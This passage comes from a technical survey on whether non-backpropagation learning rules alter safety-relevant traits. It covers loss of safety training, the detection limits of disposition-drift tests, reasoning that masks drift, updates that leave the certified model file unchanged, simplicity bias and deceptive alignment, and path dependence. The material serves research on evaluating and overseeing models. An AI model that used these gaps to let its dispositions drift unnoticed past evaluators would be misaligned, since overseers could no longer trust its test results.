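Both penalties are forms of anchoring, and they helped unevenly. The one that protects important weights halved the rate on Qwen2.5 but did little on Llama. Bach and colleagues suggest that the weights it protects matter for tasks but not necessarily for safety.

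Their own method, in the last row, works more like a gate. It skips examples with unusually large gradients, which tend to be those with expected answers much terser than the model's usual style. Training on less data explains some of the improvement, as the random fifth shows, but not most of it. The rates varied widely between stages, so the exact figures are uncertain. A Hebbian network could also use a gate but would need another way to recognize risky examples, since this one relies on the gradient of a loss.

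Forgetting isn't specific to backpropagation. Evolution strategies can also cause it, because they drift along directions that don't affect the reward. We can't tell from any of this whether a Hebbian language model would lose its safety training, or how fast.

### How small a drift can tests detect?

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, develops a way to measure changes in a model's disposition, its stable tendency to behave in particular ways, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting correction. Models answer differently each time, so Kaplan first compared pairs of samples from the same model to find out how much of an apparent change is noise. He then created drift of known strength by fine-tuning two small models on 6,000 medical answers, some of them subtly harmful.

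The smallest change the tests could reliably detect was about 3 percentage points, when Qwen3.5-9B reasoned before answering questions about whether a model seeks resources or influence beyond what its task needs. For models answering without reasoning, the limit was 6.5 to 11 points, and for refusing harmful requests it was 11 to 23 points. Halving any of these limits would take four times as many questions.

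Some of the changes that matter are smaller than those limits. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on only correct medical advice lowered its refusal rate from 87.1% to 78.6%, but that test can't reliably distinguish an 8.5-point drop from noise.

Slow drift is a particular problem for a model that learns continuously. If a trait worsened by one point with every update, a test that reliably detects only changes of 3 points or more would usually miss the difference between one version and the next. Testers should therefore compare each version with the original release, because the accumulated change would become detectable after about three updates.

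Reasoning can also hide drift. When three quarters of the medical answers were harmful, Qwen's score on the self-interest questions fell by only 1.2 points with reasoning on, within the noise. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30.4 points lower. Kaplan found that the model's reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers, so the model wasn't concealing bad intentions. But operators often shorten reasoning or turn it off to save money, and a model that passed its tests with full reasoning could then behave quite differently.

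### Learning without changing the certified file

In-Cell Learning, a method from a group at Sun Yat-sen University and elsewhere, is meant to let a model learn without changing its released file. Many released models store each weight as one of 16 possible values, which takes 4 bits. All the numbers in a small range, called a cell, round to the same stored value. If neighbouring values are 0.1 and 0.2, for example, a weight stored as 0.1 can rise to just under 0.15 and still round to 0.1.

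Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026, *In-Cell Learning*) train an update that always keeps each weight within its cell, the range of values that round to the same released weight. Rounding the updated weights therefore recovers the released file exactly. The update is a separate file, so an operator can remove it. On several published models, the method stored 83% to 99% of a set of new facts. The room inside the cells runs out as updates accumulate, and making more room requires releasing a new file.

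The training uses gradients, although a Hebbian rule could obey the same limits, since each weight needs to know only its own cell.

The certified file stays the same while the model that answers users changes. Over six successive updates, the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell by 13.7 points. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues took an update whose training had gone wrong and forced every weight back into its cell. The model's perplexity was still about 2 million, which means it had lost the ability to predict text. Keeping every weight close to its tested setting therefore does not guarantee that the model still works, let alone that its values are unchanged.

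Liu and colleagues' method guarantees that the released model, which passed its tests, can be restored after an update. They don't claim that those test results apply to the updated model.

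## Whether the preference for simple functions comes from gradient descent

If networks generalize because gradient descent tends to find simple solutions, a different learning rule might not have the same tendency. But networks with random weights also tend to compute simple functions, so some of the preference for simple functions may come from the architecture.

### What counts as simple

Researchers use "simple" for several different properties:

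- A matrix has low rank if a few patterns account for all its rows. In a rank-one table with 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 at the bottom left, the missing entry must be 6, because the bottom row is three times the top row.
- A function has low frequency if its output changes slowly as its input changes.
- A function has a short description if a short formula or program can specify it. No program can find the shortest description in general, so experimenters use stand-ins, such as how well a list of the function's outputs compresses.
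- A classifier has a linear boundary if a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, separates the categories.

These properties can conflict. Checking whether a string of 50 bits has an odd number of ones is a function with a very short description, but its answer flips whenever a single bit changes, and no flat boundary separates odd from even. A linear boundary with a thousand random coefficients takes much longer to describe, though it is flat and changing one bit usually leaves the answer the same. So a claim about simplicity bias, including the claim that simplicity favours scheming models, is incomplete without a specified measure of simplicity.

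The kind of simplicity that gradient descent favours also depends on the architecture, even among networks that all compute linear functions. As Vardi notes, gradient descent on a fully connected linear classifier finds the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples. It favours boundaries that use few inputs if each unit connects to only one unit in the next layer, and boundaries that use few frequencies if the network is convolutional.

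### Two explanations

According to the optimizer explanation, gradient descent finds simple solutions because it starts from small weights and learns the strongest patterns in the data first. The network can therefore fit the data before it has learned a complicated function.

According to the volume explanation, most weight settings that fit the data compute simple functions, so almost any search method will find a simple function. Suppose a network has 100 weights, each with 10 possible values. If a complicated function needs an exact value for every weight, only one setting computes it. But 10⁸⁰ settings compute a simple function that needs exact values for only 20 weights, because the other 80 can take any value.

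Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) review the evidence for this in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. Pérez and colleagues (2019) found that some functions are many orders of magnitude more likely than others under random weights, and that a function's probability falls roughly exponentially as its description gets longer. Mingard and colleagues (2025) changed networks so that random weights gave more chaotic functions. This weakened the bias toward simple functions and harmed generalization, which suggests that networks generalize partly because of the bias. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) cites further evidence that SGD finds a given function roughly as often as randomly sampling weights that fit the data would.

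A short calculation shows how volume could lead to good generalization. Suppose a share p of all weight settings compute the right function. These always fit the training data, while a network that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits n random examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. On average, the volume of bad networks that fit the data is therefore at most (1 − ε)ⁿ/p times the volume of right ones. With p = 10⁻²⁰ and ε = 5%, 1,000 examples bring that bound down to about 0.005, so among networks that fit the data, right ones take up far more volume than bad ones, even though they are extremely rare overall.

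### Guess and Check

Guess and Check is the most direct test of the volume explanation. It draws random values for all the weights, checks whether the network fits the training data, and draws again if it doesn't. It uses no gradient, and each draw is independent of the last, so any preference for simple functions must come from the architecture and the distribution of the random weights.

The method is far too slow for ordinary training. If networks labelled images by coin flip, about one draw in 4 billion would correctly label all 32 examples in a set with two categories. Real networks need fewer draws, but the number still rises quickly with more examples or categories.

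Chiang, Ni and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023). They used Guess and Check and SGD to fit small convolutional networks, with over 10,000 weights, to 2 to 32 images from two categories. The same network could fit the training images and still get all 10,000 test images wrong, so bad solutions existed. Yet the networks from Guess and Check did about as well on test images as those from SGD.

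That result depended on comparing networks with similar training loss. Guess and Check mostly finds networks that only just fit the data, and Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD would do much better without this matching. They also tried two gradient-free searches on more images and categories. One changes a single weight at a time, and the other tries random changes near the best solution so far. Both also found networks that generalized about as well as SGD's, but because they search locally, their success isn't direct evidence for the volume explanation.

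An earlier experiment in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* supports the same conclusion. It trained one image network with 11 gradient methods and 2 non-gradient methods, and all of them generalized far better than a linear model. That rules out a bias unique to SGD, though the optimizers still differed.

Peleg and Hein (2024) later repeated the Guess and Check comparison and found that SGD generalized better, especially in wide networks. They attributed the earlier result to the choice of initial weights and the way Chiang and colleagues had normalized the loss.

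### What width and depth do

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied a problem simple enough to prove results about. A network multiplies several weight matrices together, sometimes with a nonlinearity in between, and must recover a hidden low-rank matrix from a limited number of measurements. In their experiments on width, the network had 15 measurements of a 5 by 5 matrix of rank one.

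They proved that as the layers get wider, Guess and Check becomes no better than chance, meaning that a solution that fits the measurements is no more likely to generalize than random weights that ignore the data. With weights from a normal distribution, any difference shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. This happens because the entries of the product matrix become independent. In the table with 1, 2 and 3, knowing those three entries would then reveal nothing about the fourth. The proof covers activation functions for which flipping the input's sign flips the output's, such as tanh or no nonlinearity, and assumes a fixed threshold for what counts as fitting the data.

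An older theorem shows that gradient descent does recover the hidden matrix in a two-layer linear version, if it starts from very small weights and the measurements are suitable. So in some cases a network provably needs gradient descent, or something like it, to generalize.

They proved the opposite for growing depth. The chance that Guess and Check fails to generalize falls at least as fast as one over the depth. Multiplying many random matrices tends to stretch one direction far more than the others, so the product is almost rank one before any data is used. If each layer stretched one direction twice as much as another, ten layers would stretch it 1,024 times as much. This proof has stricter assumptions: no nonlinearity, a hidden matrix of rank one, suitable measurements, and weights rescaled to keep the product at a constant size.

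The depth result is a clear example of architecture alone producing a simple solution, but it works because the hidden matrix also has rank one. The same architecture would be a poor choice for a hidden matrix of high rank.

### Small networks inside large ones

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a more general result for ReLU networks, whose units output zero when their weighted sum is negative. The result concerns how often a network will be wrong on new inputs if it is drawn uniformly at random from all those that fit the training data to within a small tolerance.

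Suppose a small network of width w and depth d computes the right function. We can place a copy of it inside a larger network of width W and depth D and give every extra unit a bias negative enough that it always outputs zero. The weights leading out of those units multiply zeros, so they can take any value. The copied weights can also vary slightly without changing the output much. Each small solution therefore corresponds to an enormous volume of weight settings in the larger network. Earlier proofs of this kind, such as one by Buzaglo and colleagues (2024), required weights to come from a limited set of values, while this one allows any value within a fixed range.

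The resulting bound on the error rate with n training examples is about

w·d·W·D / n,

ignoring constants and logarithms. Take w = 10, d = 2, W = 1,000 and D = 10. The large network has about 9 million weights, but the number of examples needed grows in proportion to 200,000. Nobody has to know the small network or its size for the bound to hold.

The basic theorem assumes that all labels are correct. Madhow and Wang extended it, with a weaker guarantee, to data in which an adversary has changed some labels. If a fixed fraction of labels are wrong, the error bound is roughly that fraction times the width of the large network. With a width of 100 and 1% wrong labels, the bound allows an error rate of 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

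Madhow and Wang acknowledge that nobody can run this learning rule on a real network. The theorem shows that a method with no preference for simplicity can generalize, given enough data, but it doesn't compare that method with gradient descent.

### Exact gradients, different solutions

If the volume of parameter space that each function occupies fully explained the preference for simple functions, changing only the optimizer would make little difference. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Rich and the Simple*, using two-layer networks and data from two categories. One category formed a single cluster on the left, and the other formed two clusters, at the upper right and lower right. The best boundary bends around the left cluster. Gradient descent learned a straight vertical boundary, while Adam learned a bent one.

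They also proved a version of this result for unlimited data, fixed output weights, a simplified loss and Adam without momentum. The clusters push a hidden unit's weights in a consistent direction horizontally, but the upper and lower clusters partly cancel vertically, so the vertical slope is smaller. Gradient descent mostly follows the larger slope, so the unit turns towards the horizontal. Adam without momentum takes equal steps in both directions, so units that favour the category on the right end up pointing diagonally.

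On new data from the same clusters, the difference was tiny. With 5,000 examples and 1,000 hidden units, Adam's accuracy was 0.32 percentage points higher, and moving the clusters closer together raised this to about 0.6 points. It was much larger when training data contained a misleading shortcut:

| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, with the colour cue reversed | 66.6% | 86% |
| Digit and vehicle images, worst group | 0.8% | 14.2% |
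| The same, after retraining the last layer on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Artificial yes-or-no features | 89.6% | 97.9% |

In the first test, every training image of a 0 had a red patch and every 1 or 2 had a green one, and the researchers swapped the colours for testing. The preference for simple functions hurt here because colour was the simpler cue. The SGD network agreed with a linear model on 95.5% of test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network. In the second test, each image combined a digit with a photograph of a car or truck. The photograph always matched the label, while the digit matched it 95% of the time. Both networks did badly when the digit and photograph disagreed, but the Adam network's hidden layers had learned more about the vehicles.

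Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, varied how strongly an optimizer rescales each weight's step, from roughly SGD with momentum to roughly Adam. The updates were spread differently across the weights even at the same training loss, which suggests that the difference is not only due to Adam being further along in training. Most of the effect of changing the learning rate disappeared in this comparison.

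### Muon and the order of learning

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) studies Muon, an optimizer designed to even out updates. In linear networks that start from small weights, gradient descent learns patterns one at a time, from strongest to weakest, while Muon learns them all together.

Suppose a network has to learn two patterns, with strengths 4 and 1, using a separate pair of weights for each. Every weight starts at 0.001, and the product of each pair must reach its pattern's strength. Under gradient descent with tiny steps, the strong pattern is half learned at time 1.9 and the weak one at 6.9. In between, the network has a simple, rank-one solution. A simplified version of Muon raises all four weights at the same speed, so the weak pattern is half learned at 0.7 and the strong one at 1.4, with no long stage at rank one.

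Skipping that stage makes training faster but can lead to a worse solution. In one task, a network had to convert four numbers into four output vectors. There were seven input encodings and seven outputs, and training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations. SGD learned one shared solution that also worked on the other 35. Simplified Muon fitted the training combinations just as well but failed on the rest.

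A shared route grows fastest under gradient descent because it receives updates from every combination. Muon removes that advantage. A small transformer showed a similar difference when it learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with SGD, it handled steps of −2, which were not in its training data, nearly as well as steps of 2. It did poorly on steps of −2 when trained with Muon, and Adam also failed to generalize.

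But the preference for simplicity could also hurt SGD. Dragutinović and colleagues added one pixel to each handwritten digit, whose position revealed the label. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied mainly on the digit's shape and did better than Muon on images without the pixel. When the pixel was bright, it became the dominant feature and SGD did worse. This qualifies Vasudeva and colleagues' finding that Adam handles shortcuts better, because the result depends on which feature is stronger.

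These are small tasks, chosen because the theory suggested Muon would struggle with them. The results don't show that language models trained with Muon generalize worse. But the models and data were the same for both optimizers, so the learned solution can depend on how the optimizer uses the gradient.

Pascanu and colleagues argue more broadly that the optimizer affects which functions a network can learn in practice, so researchers should design optimizers for the solutions they produce as well as for speed. In their view, the range of functions an architecture can represent in theory is a poor guide to what training will find. The Muon results support this, since the shared solution was available to both optimizers but only one found it.

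### When the optimizer matters

Part of the disagreement over Guess and Check may come from differences in how much data the studies used. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples. Yang and colleagues (2026) used much more data, estimated volumes with a method from physics, and found that typical solutions often generalized at least as well as SGD's.

Pakman and colleagues tested the range in between. They used networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1 and estimated how many settings had each combination of training and test accuracy. Their method wanders through weight settings and becomes less likely to return to combinations it has already visited often, which lets it reach very rare ones. The longest run took 645 hours. These are the test accuracies for their basic network, with about 76,000 weights:

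| Training examples | Digits, random | Digits, gradient | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

With more data, the advantage of gradient training fell from 30 points to 13.5 on digits and from 27 to 9 on clothing. It also shrank in most of the other comparisons.

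The accuracy gap makes random sampling look somewhat better than it is, because both accuracies are approaching 100%. On digits, the random network made 1.7 times as many errors as the gradient-trained one with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600, but on clothing the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The gradient-trained networks used Adam, so the comparison doesn't isolate the bias of plain gradient descent.

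The amount of data also helps reconcile the theorems. Alexander and colleagues hold the number of measurements fixed as the network gets wider, while Madhow and Wang's bound weakens with width unless the number of examples also grows. Both results are consistent with a volume bias that needs enough data to take effect.

The amount of data can't explain the shortcut experiments, because more images with the same colour cue would give no evidence that the cue was misleading. Volume arguments mostly concern new examples from the same source as the training data, and on such examples SGD and Adam differed by less than one point in the cluster experiments. The optimizer matters most where the training examples don't determine the answer, either because there are few of them or because the network is later given a different kind of input.

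### Expectations for other learning rules

Gradient descent, Adam and Muon all used gradients from backpropagation in these experiments, yet they tended toward different solutions. So backpropagation by itself isn't the source of the simplicity bias. Replacing backpropagation leaves the architecture's bias in place and may change the optimizer's bias, depending on the new rule.

Gradient estimators should have a simplicity bias from both sources. With plain SGD, they follow the same slopes as backpropagation on average and should usually learn strong patterns first. When both use Adam, evolution strategies (ES) might keep more of this bias than backpropagation does. Suppose two weights have slopes of 0.1 and 0.001. With exact slopes, Adam moves both weights equally fast. If noise scatters both estimates by about 1, Adam divides both by about 1, and the average steps keep the slopes' ratio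 of 100 to 1. But ES also drifts along directions that don't affect the score, which could bring its solutions closer to a random sample of the ones that fit and so give volume more influence.

The main experiments on ES don't settle this. Lehman and colleagues measured how well networks trained by ES tolerate noise in their weights, and other researchers have measured whether ES finds flat solutions. Neither property is the same as computing a simple function. Training a network by ES on the three clusters, or on digits with a telltale pixel, would test this more directly.

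Pseudo-gradients should keep the architecture's bias but may change the order of learning. In the earlier example with patterns of strength 4 and 1, if random feedback passes each error back with a fixed weight of 1, the strong pattern is half learned at time 0.47 and the weak one at 1.18. The strong pattern is still learned first, but its lead is smaller, and there is no long plateau because the lower weights grow even when the upper ones are near zero. Real random feedback also mixes the patterns, which could disturb the order further.

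Predictive coding may do the reverse. For a pattern of strength s, the settled energy of a two-weight network gives a growth rate near zero of

(s² + √(s⁴ + 4s²)) / 2.

That is about 16.9 for the strong pattern and 1.6 for the weak one, compared with 4 and 1 under gradient descent. Both patterns start growing sooner, but the strong one gains a larger relative lead. The quick escapes from low-rank solutions in Innocenti's thesis are related evidence, but the time a network spends at simple solutions doesn't establish whether its final function is simpler.

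Local objectives can create a simplicity bias of their own. A layer that has to predict the category through a linear classifier will favour features that let a linear boundary separate the categories. Wang, Ni and colleagues measured this effect in the early modules of their locally trained networks. Forward-forward learning's goodness score seems to favour low rank instead, although Wu and colleagues measured the rank of its error signals, not of the final function.

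For Hebbian rules such as Oja's, the simplicity of the learned function depends more on the inputs than on the task. The volume argument applies less directly, because it concerns weights that fit the training labels, which an unsupervised Hebbian layer doesn't use. The architecture still contributes, since random hidden weights alone gave Journé and colleagues' network about half of its ImageNet accuracy.

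## Whether training outcomes depend more or less on the path taken

If the preference for simple functions is strong enough, similar training runs should end at roughly the same simple function, whatever happens early on. In his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger called this low path dependence. Under high path dependence, runs can reach very different models depending on the route each one took. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but thought both were plausible, and his argument about scheming differs between the two cases.

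*Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, by Hebbar and Hubinger, divides path dependence into separate properties. One is that models trained with different random seeds, and so with different starting weights and data orders, end up different. Another is that features learned early in training survive. Hebbar and Hubinger suspected that these properties occur together but had no proof.

### Weights, mechanisms and behaviour

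Two trained networks can differ in their weights, in how they compute an answer, or in how they respond to new inputs.

To compare weights, researchers measure the loss along the straight line between the two networks' weights. If the loss stays low, the networks are linearly mode connected. If it rises, the size of the rise is called the loss barrier. In the two-weight network, gradient descent from 0.5 and 2 ends at 0.93 and 2.15, and from −0.5 and −2 it ends at −0.93 and −2.15. These two solutions compute exactly the same function, but halfway between them both weights are zero and the loss is 2, so a barrier doesn't prove that two networks behave differently. Larger networks can also have the same hidden units in a different order, so researchers often match the units before measuring the barrier.

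Frankle and colleagues used barriers to find out when training settles on a region of solutions. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), they trained two copies of a network with the data in different orders. According to the summary in *Model Merging* (2026), standard vision models become stable early in training, after which both copies end in the same connected region. In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues gave both copies identical data in the same order but slightly changed the weights of one. Changing a single weight was enough to separate the copies early in training, but not later. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than networks that started from random weights.

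Comparing two networks' activations gives some evidence about whether they use the same mechanism. Researchers show both networks the same inputs and check whether the same pairs of inputs produce similar activations in the hidden layers of each. This comparison doesn't depend on the order of the units. To compare behaviour, they test the networks on inputs unlike the training data and measure how often their answers differ.

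### Equal scores, different rules

In the classic example, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test examples, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On sentences that swapped subject and object (a doctor visiting a lawyer doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor), scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, later found that loss barriers separated fine-tuned models that mostly ignored word order from those that used syntax.

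Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. A network could succeed in training either by checking that there were as many opening as closing parentheses or by checking that they were properly nested. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. On strings with equal counts but bad nesting, most networks clustered around the behavior expected from one rule or the other. Among networks with two or three layers, the rule depended on the random seed and the training settings.

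A third cluster classified unfamiliar strings by their first symbol alone. That rule is too inaccurate to explain the networks' training scores. Li and colleagues suspect it is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on new ones. The rule remained only in one-layer networks trained without weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If their explanation is right, a feature learned early in training can persist unnoticed until the inputs change.

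Larger language models seem to make more similar predictions across random seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared next-word predictions in models with 14 million to 410 million weights, using five seeds per size from the runs released with *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). The predictions grew more alike until about training step 256, diverged until about step 2,000, and then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never did. On rare words, the models ended training further apart than they had started. Scale may therefore make predictions on common inputs less path-dependent well before it does so for unusual inputs, which matter more for safety.

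### How much a network remembers

Plain SGD can reach a poor solution if it starts from a bad enough point. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) trained image networks first on random labels and then on the correct ones. With plain SGD, a ResNet fitted all the correct CIFAR-10 labels but scored only 56.0% on test images, compared with 84.8% from a random start. It had barely moved from the bad starting point. With weight decay and randomly altered copies of the training images, the bad start hardly mattered, and the network scored 94.2% from it and 94.7% from a random start. Nobody would choose such a start in practice, but the experiment shows that SGD's own bias isn't always enough to lead it to a good solution.

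*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar effect from varying the size of a ResNet's random starting weights. Under SGD with a low learning rate, test accuracy ranged from 85.0% with the smallest weights to 58.6% with the largest, although every version fitted at least 99.5% of the training data. Training for 5,000 epochs left the gap almost unchanged. Under the same conditions, the gap was only 4 to 5 points with Adam or Muon. It vanished under a well-tuned SGD recipe with a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered images.

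The two-weight network suggests why weight decay helps. Gradient descent preserves the difference w2² − w1², so the final weights depend on the starting weights. Weight decay shrinks this difference towards zero, so any two positive starting weights both end just below 1.41. Path dependence is therefore partly a property of the whole training recipe, and replacing backpropagation while keeping strong weight decay might change it less than expected.

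Changing the optimizer can affect a network's predictions more than changing the seed. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of network to forecast how much stock prices would fluctuate, using SGD, Adam and Muon. They gave each pair of optimizers the same starting weights and data order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the two optimizers' predictions were 1.3 to 7.8 times as far apart as those from repeated runs of either one. The predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the errors differed in size by less than 0.7%. The exception was Adam against Muon on a transformer, the comparison closest to current language models.

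This task leaves a lot of room for disagreement because it is so noisy that a simple linear model slightly outperformed every network. All three optimizers also used gradients from backpropagation. Still, the study gives us reason to expect that a new learning rule could change a network's behaviour without changing its test score.

The order of the data can also create differences that appear only after further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) gave copies of a partly trained language model different text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. After identical instruction training, a copy that had ended on safety text and one that had ended on web text scored within about a point of each other. Training both on the same human-style preferences between answers then lowered the web copy's rate of refusing harmful requests by 32.2 points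 and the safety copy's by 24.0. The safety text gave this protection only when it came last, and the effect nearly disappeared when the final stretch was a tiny fraction of the training so far.

Early training data can also matter. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026), language models with up to 1 billion weights ended with a substantially higher loss on English if they spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish. But those models also saw less English, so order may not explain the whole gap. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that models went through the same broad phases under four orderings of the data, and that differences in training stability narrowed with scale.

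### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies (ES) add noise through the perturbed copies, a source of variation that backpropagation doesn't have. A larger population averages out more of this noise. By the random-walk formula for fine-tuning, using four times as many copies halves the distance the weights drift. With an enormous population, only the starting weights and the data order would still differ between runs.

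Even so, two runs from the same random weights would probably diverge. Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight early in training was enough to make two networks trained by backpropagation diverge, and no practical population size would make the noise in evolution strategies that small. Smoothing counteracts this divergence, because the slow drift towards flat solutions can make the result depend less on where training started.

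There are some direct measurements from fine-tuning. Hoy and colleagues repeated their experiment with three seeds, training a language model on four tasks in turn. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds, in percentage points, for each task just after training on it. It also shows the variation in the original model's scores before any fine-tuning:

| Task | ES | GRPO | Original model, ES runs | Original model, GRPO runs |
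|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 0.70 | 4.86 | 0.20 | 2.11 |
| Math | 0.42 | 5.89 | 0.35 | 4.01 |
| Chemistry | 1.01 | 7.34 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.60 | 1.31 | 0.23 | 1.39 |

ES looks much more consistent than GRPO, but some of the difference may come from testing. The original model is the same in every run, so any variation in its scores comes from the testing. Variation of that size could explain much of GRPO's spread on math and all of it on reading comprehension, but little of it on chemistry. After all four tasks, Countdown accuracy varied more under ES than under GRPO, with standard deviations of 8.78 and 3.77. ES may produce consistent results on the task being trained but less consistent results on tasks the model forgets.

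Two ES runs should also end far apart in their weights. If each drifts a distance of 87 in its own random direction, as in the first task, they end about 123 apart. There should be no barrier between them, just as there was none between ES and GRPO, though this may not hold if ES starts from random weights.

### Random feedback

Random feedback adds a source of variation, the feedback matrix, but keeping that matrix fixed can make the starting weights matter less. *Align, then memorise* reports a test of this on four-layer networks trained on digits and small photographs. Networks trained with backpropagation from different starting weights ended with almost perpendicular weights, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.01. When the networks were instead trained with direct feedback alignment, using the same feedback matrices, the similarity was between 0.5 and 1.

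Similarly, in the two-weight network, a backward weight of +1 leads to positive final weights even if both weights start negative. Two laboratories could therefore make their networks' weights more alike by sharing a feedback matrix. This comparison of weights doesn't test whether the networks would also agree more on unfamiliar inputs.

Feedback with the wrong signs can stop a small ReLU network from learning, but the risk falls quickly as the network gets wider. In *Align, then memorise*, a network trained to imitate one with two hidden units needs at least two feedback weights with the right sign. If the signs are random, this happens half the time with three hidden units and 96% of the time with eight.

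The starting weights still matter. *Random Feedback Alignment Algorithms to train Neural Networks* (2023) describes simulations in which the starting weights were a scaled-down copy of the feedback matrix. The updates then followed the gradient more closely, but this can make performance worse.

### Predictions for the other rules

The predictions for local objectives, predictive coding and Hebbian rules come from how the rules work, not from comparisons of trained networks.

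A layer with a local objective can't revise its features to suit the layers above, so early features should persist, but they won't necessarily differ between runs. A greedy first layer may discard a feature that is useful only in combination with others, whatever the seed. Kwok and colleagues also found that shallower networks were more stable, which suggests that a layer trained alone might vary less. But if different seeds do produce different early features, the later layers can't correct them, and the differences could grow with depth.

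Predictive coding changes which way a network leaves a saddle point. Suppose the two-weight network starts very close to zero, with weights of 0.002 and −0.001. Gradient descent leaves along (1, 1), and since the sum of the weights is positive, both end positive. Predictive coding leaves along roughly (1, 2.4), which gives the negative second weight more influence, so both end negative. The starting weights still determine the outcome under each method, but the two methods reach different outcomes from the same start. Predictive coding also leaves faster, so the random choice of batches has less time to change the direction of exit. In a larger network, this could make runs from the same start more alike, without making runs from different starts agree.

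Hebbian rules can depend heavily on the order of the data. Suppose a neuron with two inputs follows Oja's rule, and the inputs have a correlation of 0.8 in half the data and −0.8 in the other half. If the halves arrive one after the other, the final weights reflect whichever came last. If the data are thoroughly shuffled, the correlations cancel, no direction has more variance than another, and on average the weights keep the direction they started in. Because order can matter this much, two copies of a system that keep learning while in use could diverge even if they receive the same requests in a different order.

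## Whether shared and tangled features depend on backpropagation

Networks with the same test score can also differ in how they arrange what they have learned. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Networks would be easier to understand if each neuron responded to one feature, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that neurons matching a single feature seem to be rare in large language models. If backpropagation causes this mixing, another learning rule might produce networks that are easier to understand.

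### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition means storing more features than a layer has dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example in which two neurons represent three colours. Red is the pair of activations (1, 0), green is (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is (−0.5, −0.87), so the three directions are 120 degrees apart. The first neuron responds to all three colours and the second to green and blue, so both are polysemantic.

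A colour's reading is the sum of the products of the activations and that colour's direction. If only red is present, the readings are 1 for red and −0.5 for green and blue. The two false readings are called interference. A ReLU turns both into zero, so the answer is exactly right. If red and green are both present, each has a reading of only 0.5. If all three are present, the directions cancel and every reading is zero.

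So the arrangement works well only if the colours rarely occur together. Suppose each is present with probability p, independently of the others, and the loss is the squared error summed over the three readings. With overlapping directions, the average loss is 1.5p²(1 + p). If red and green instead get a neuron each and the guess for blue is always p, the average loss is p(1 − p).

| Chance that each colour is present | Loss with overlapping directions | Loss with blue left out |
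|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.004 | 0.048 |
| 20% | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 33.3% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.25 |

Elhage and colleagues saw the same trade-off in small trained networks that had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Larger layers can fit many more features this way, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues caution that it's unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

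None of the losses in the table depend on which rule trained the network, so the pressure to overlap sparse features is the same under any rule that lowers the same loss. Evolution strategies, activation perturbation, random feedback and predictive coding should therefore all lead to superposition if they train the network well enough.

Hebbian rules may not lead a network to represent more features than it has neurons. Suppose three independent features with different variances feed two linear neurons, which follow a version of Oja's rule that makes them learn different directions. The neurons will keep the two features with the most variance and drop the third, because the rule depends on variances and correlations, not on how rarely a feature appears. The neurons could still be polysemantic, since some versions of the rule determine only the plane that their weight vectors span, so each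 neuron can respond to a mixture of the two features.

### Sharing when there is room to spare

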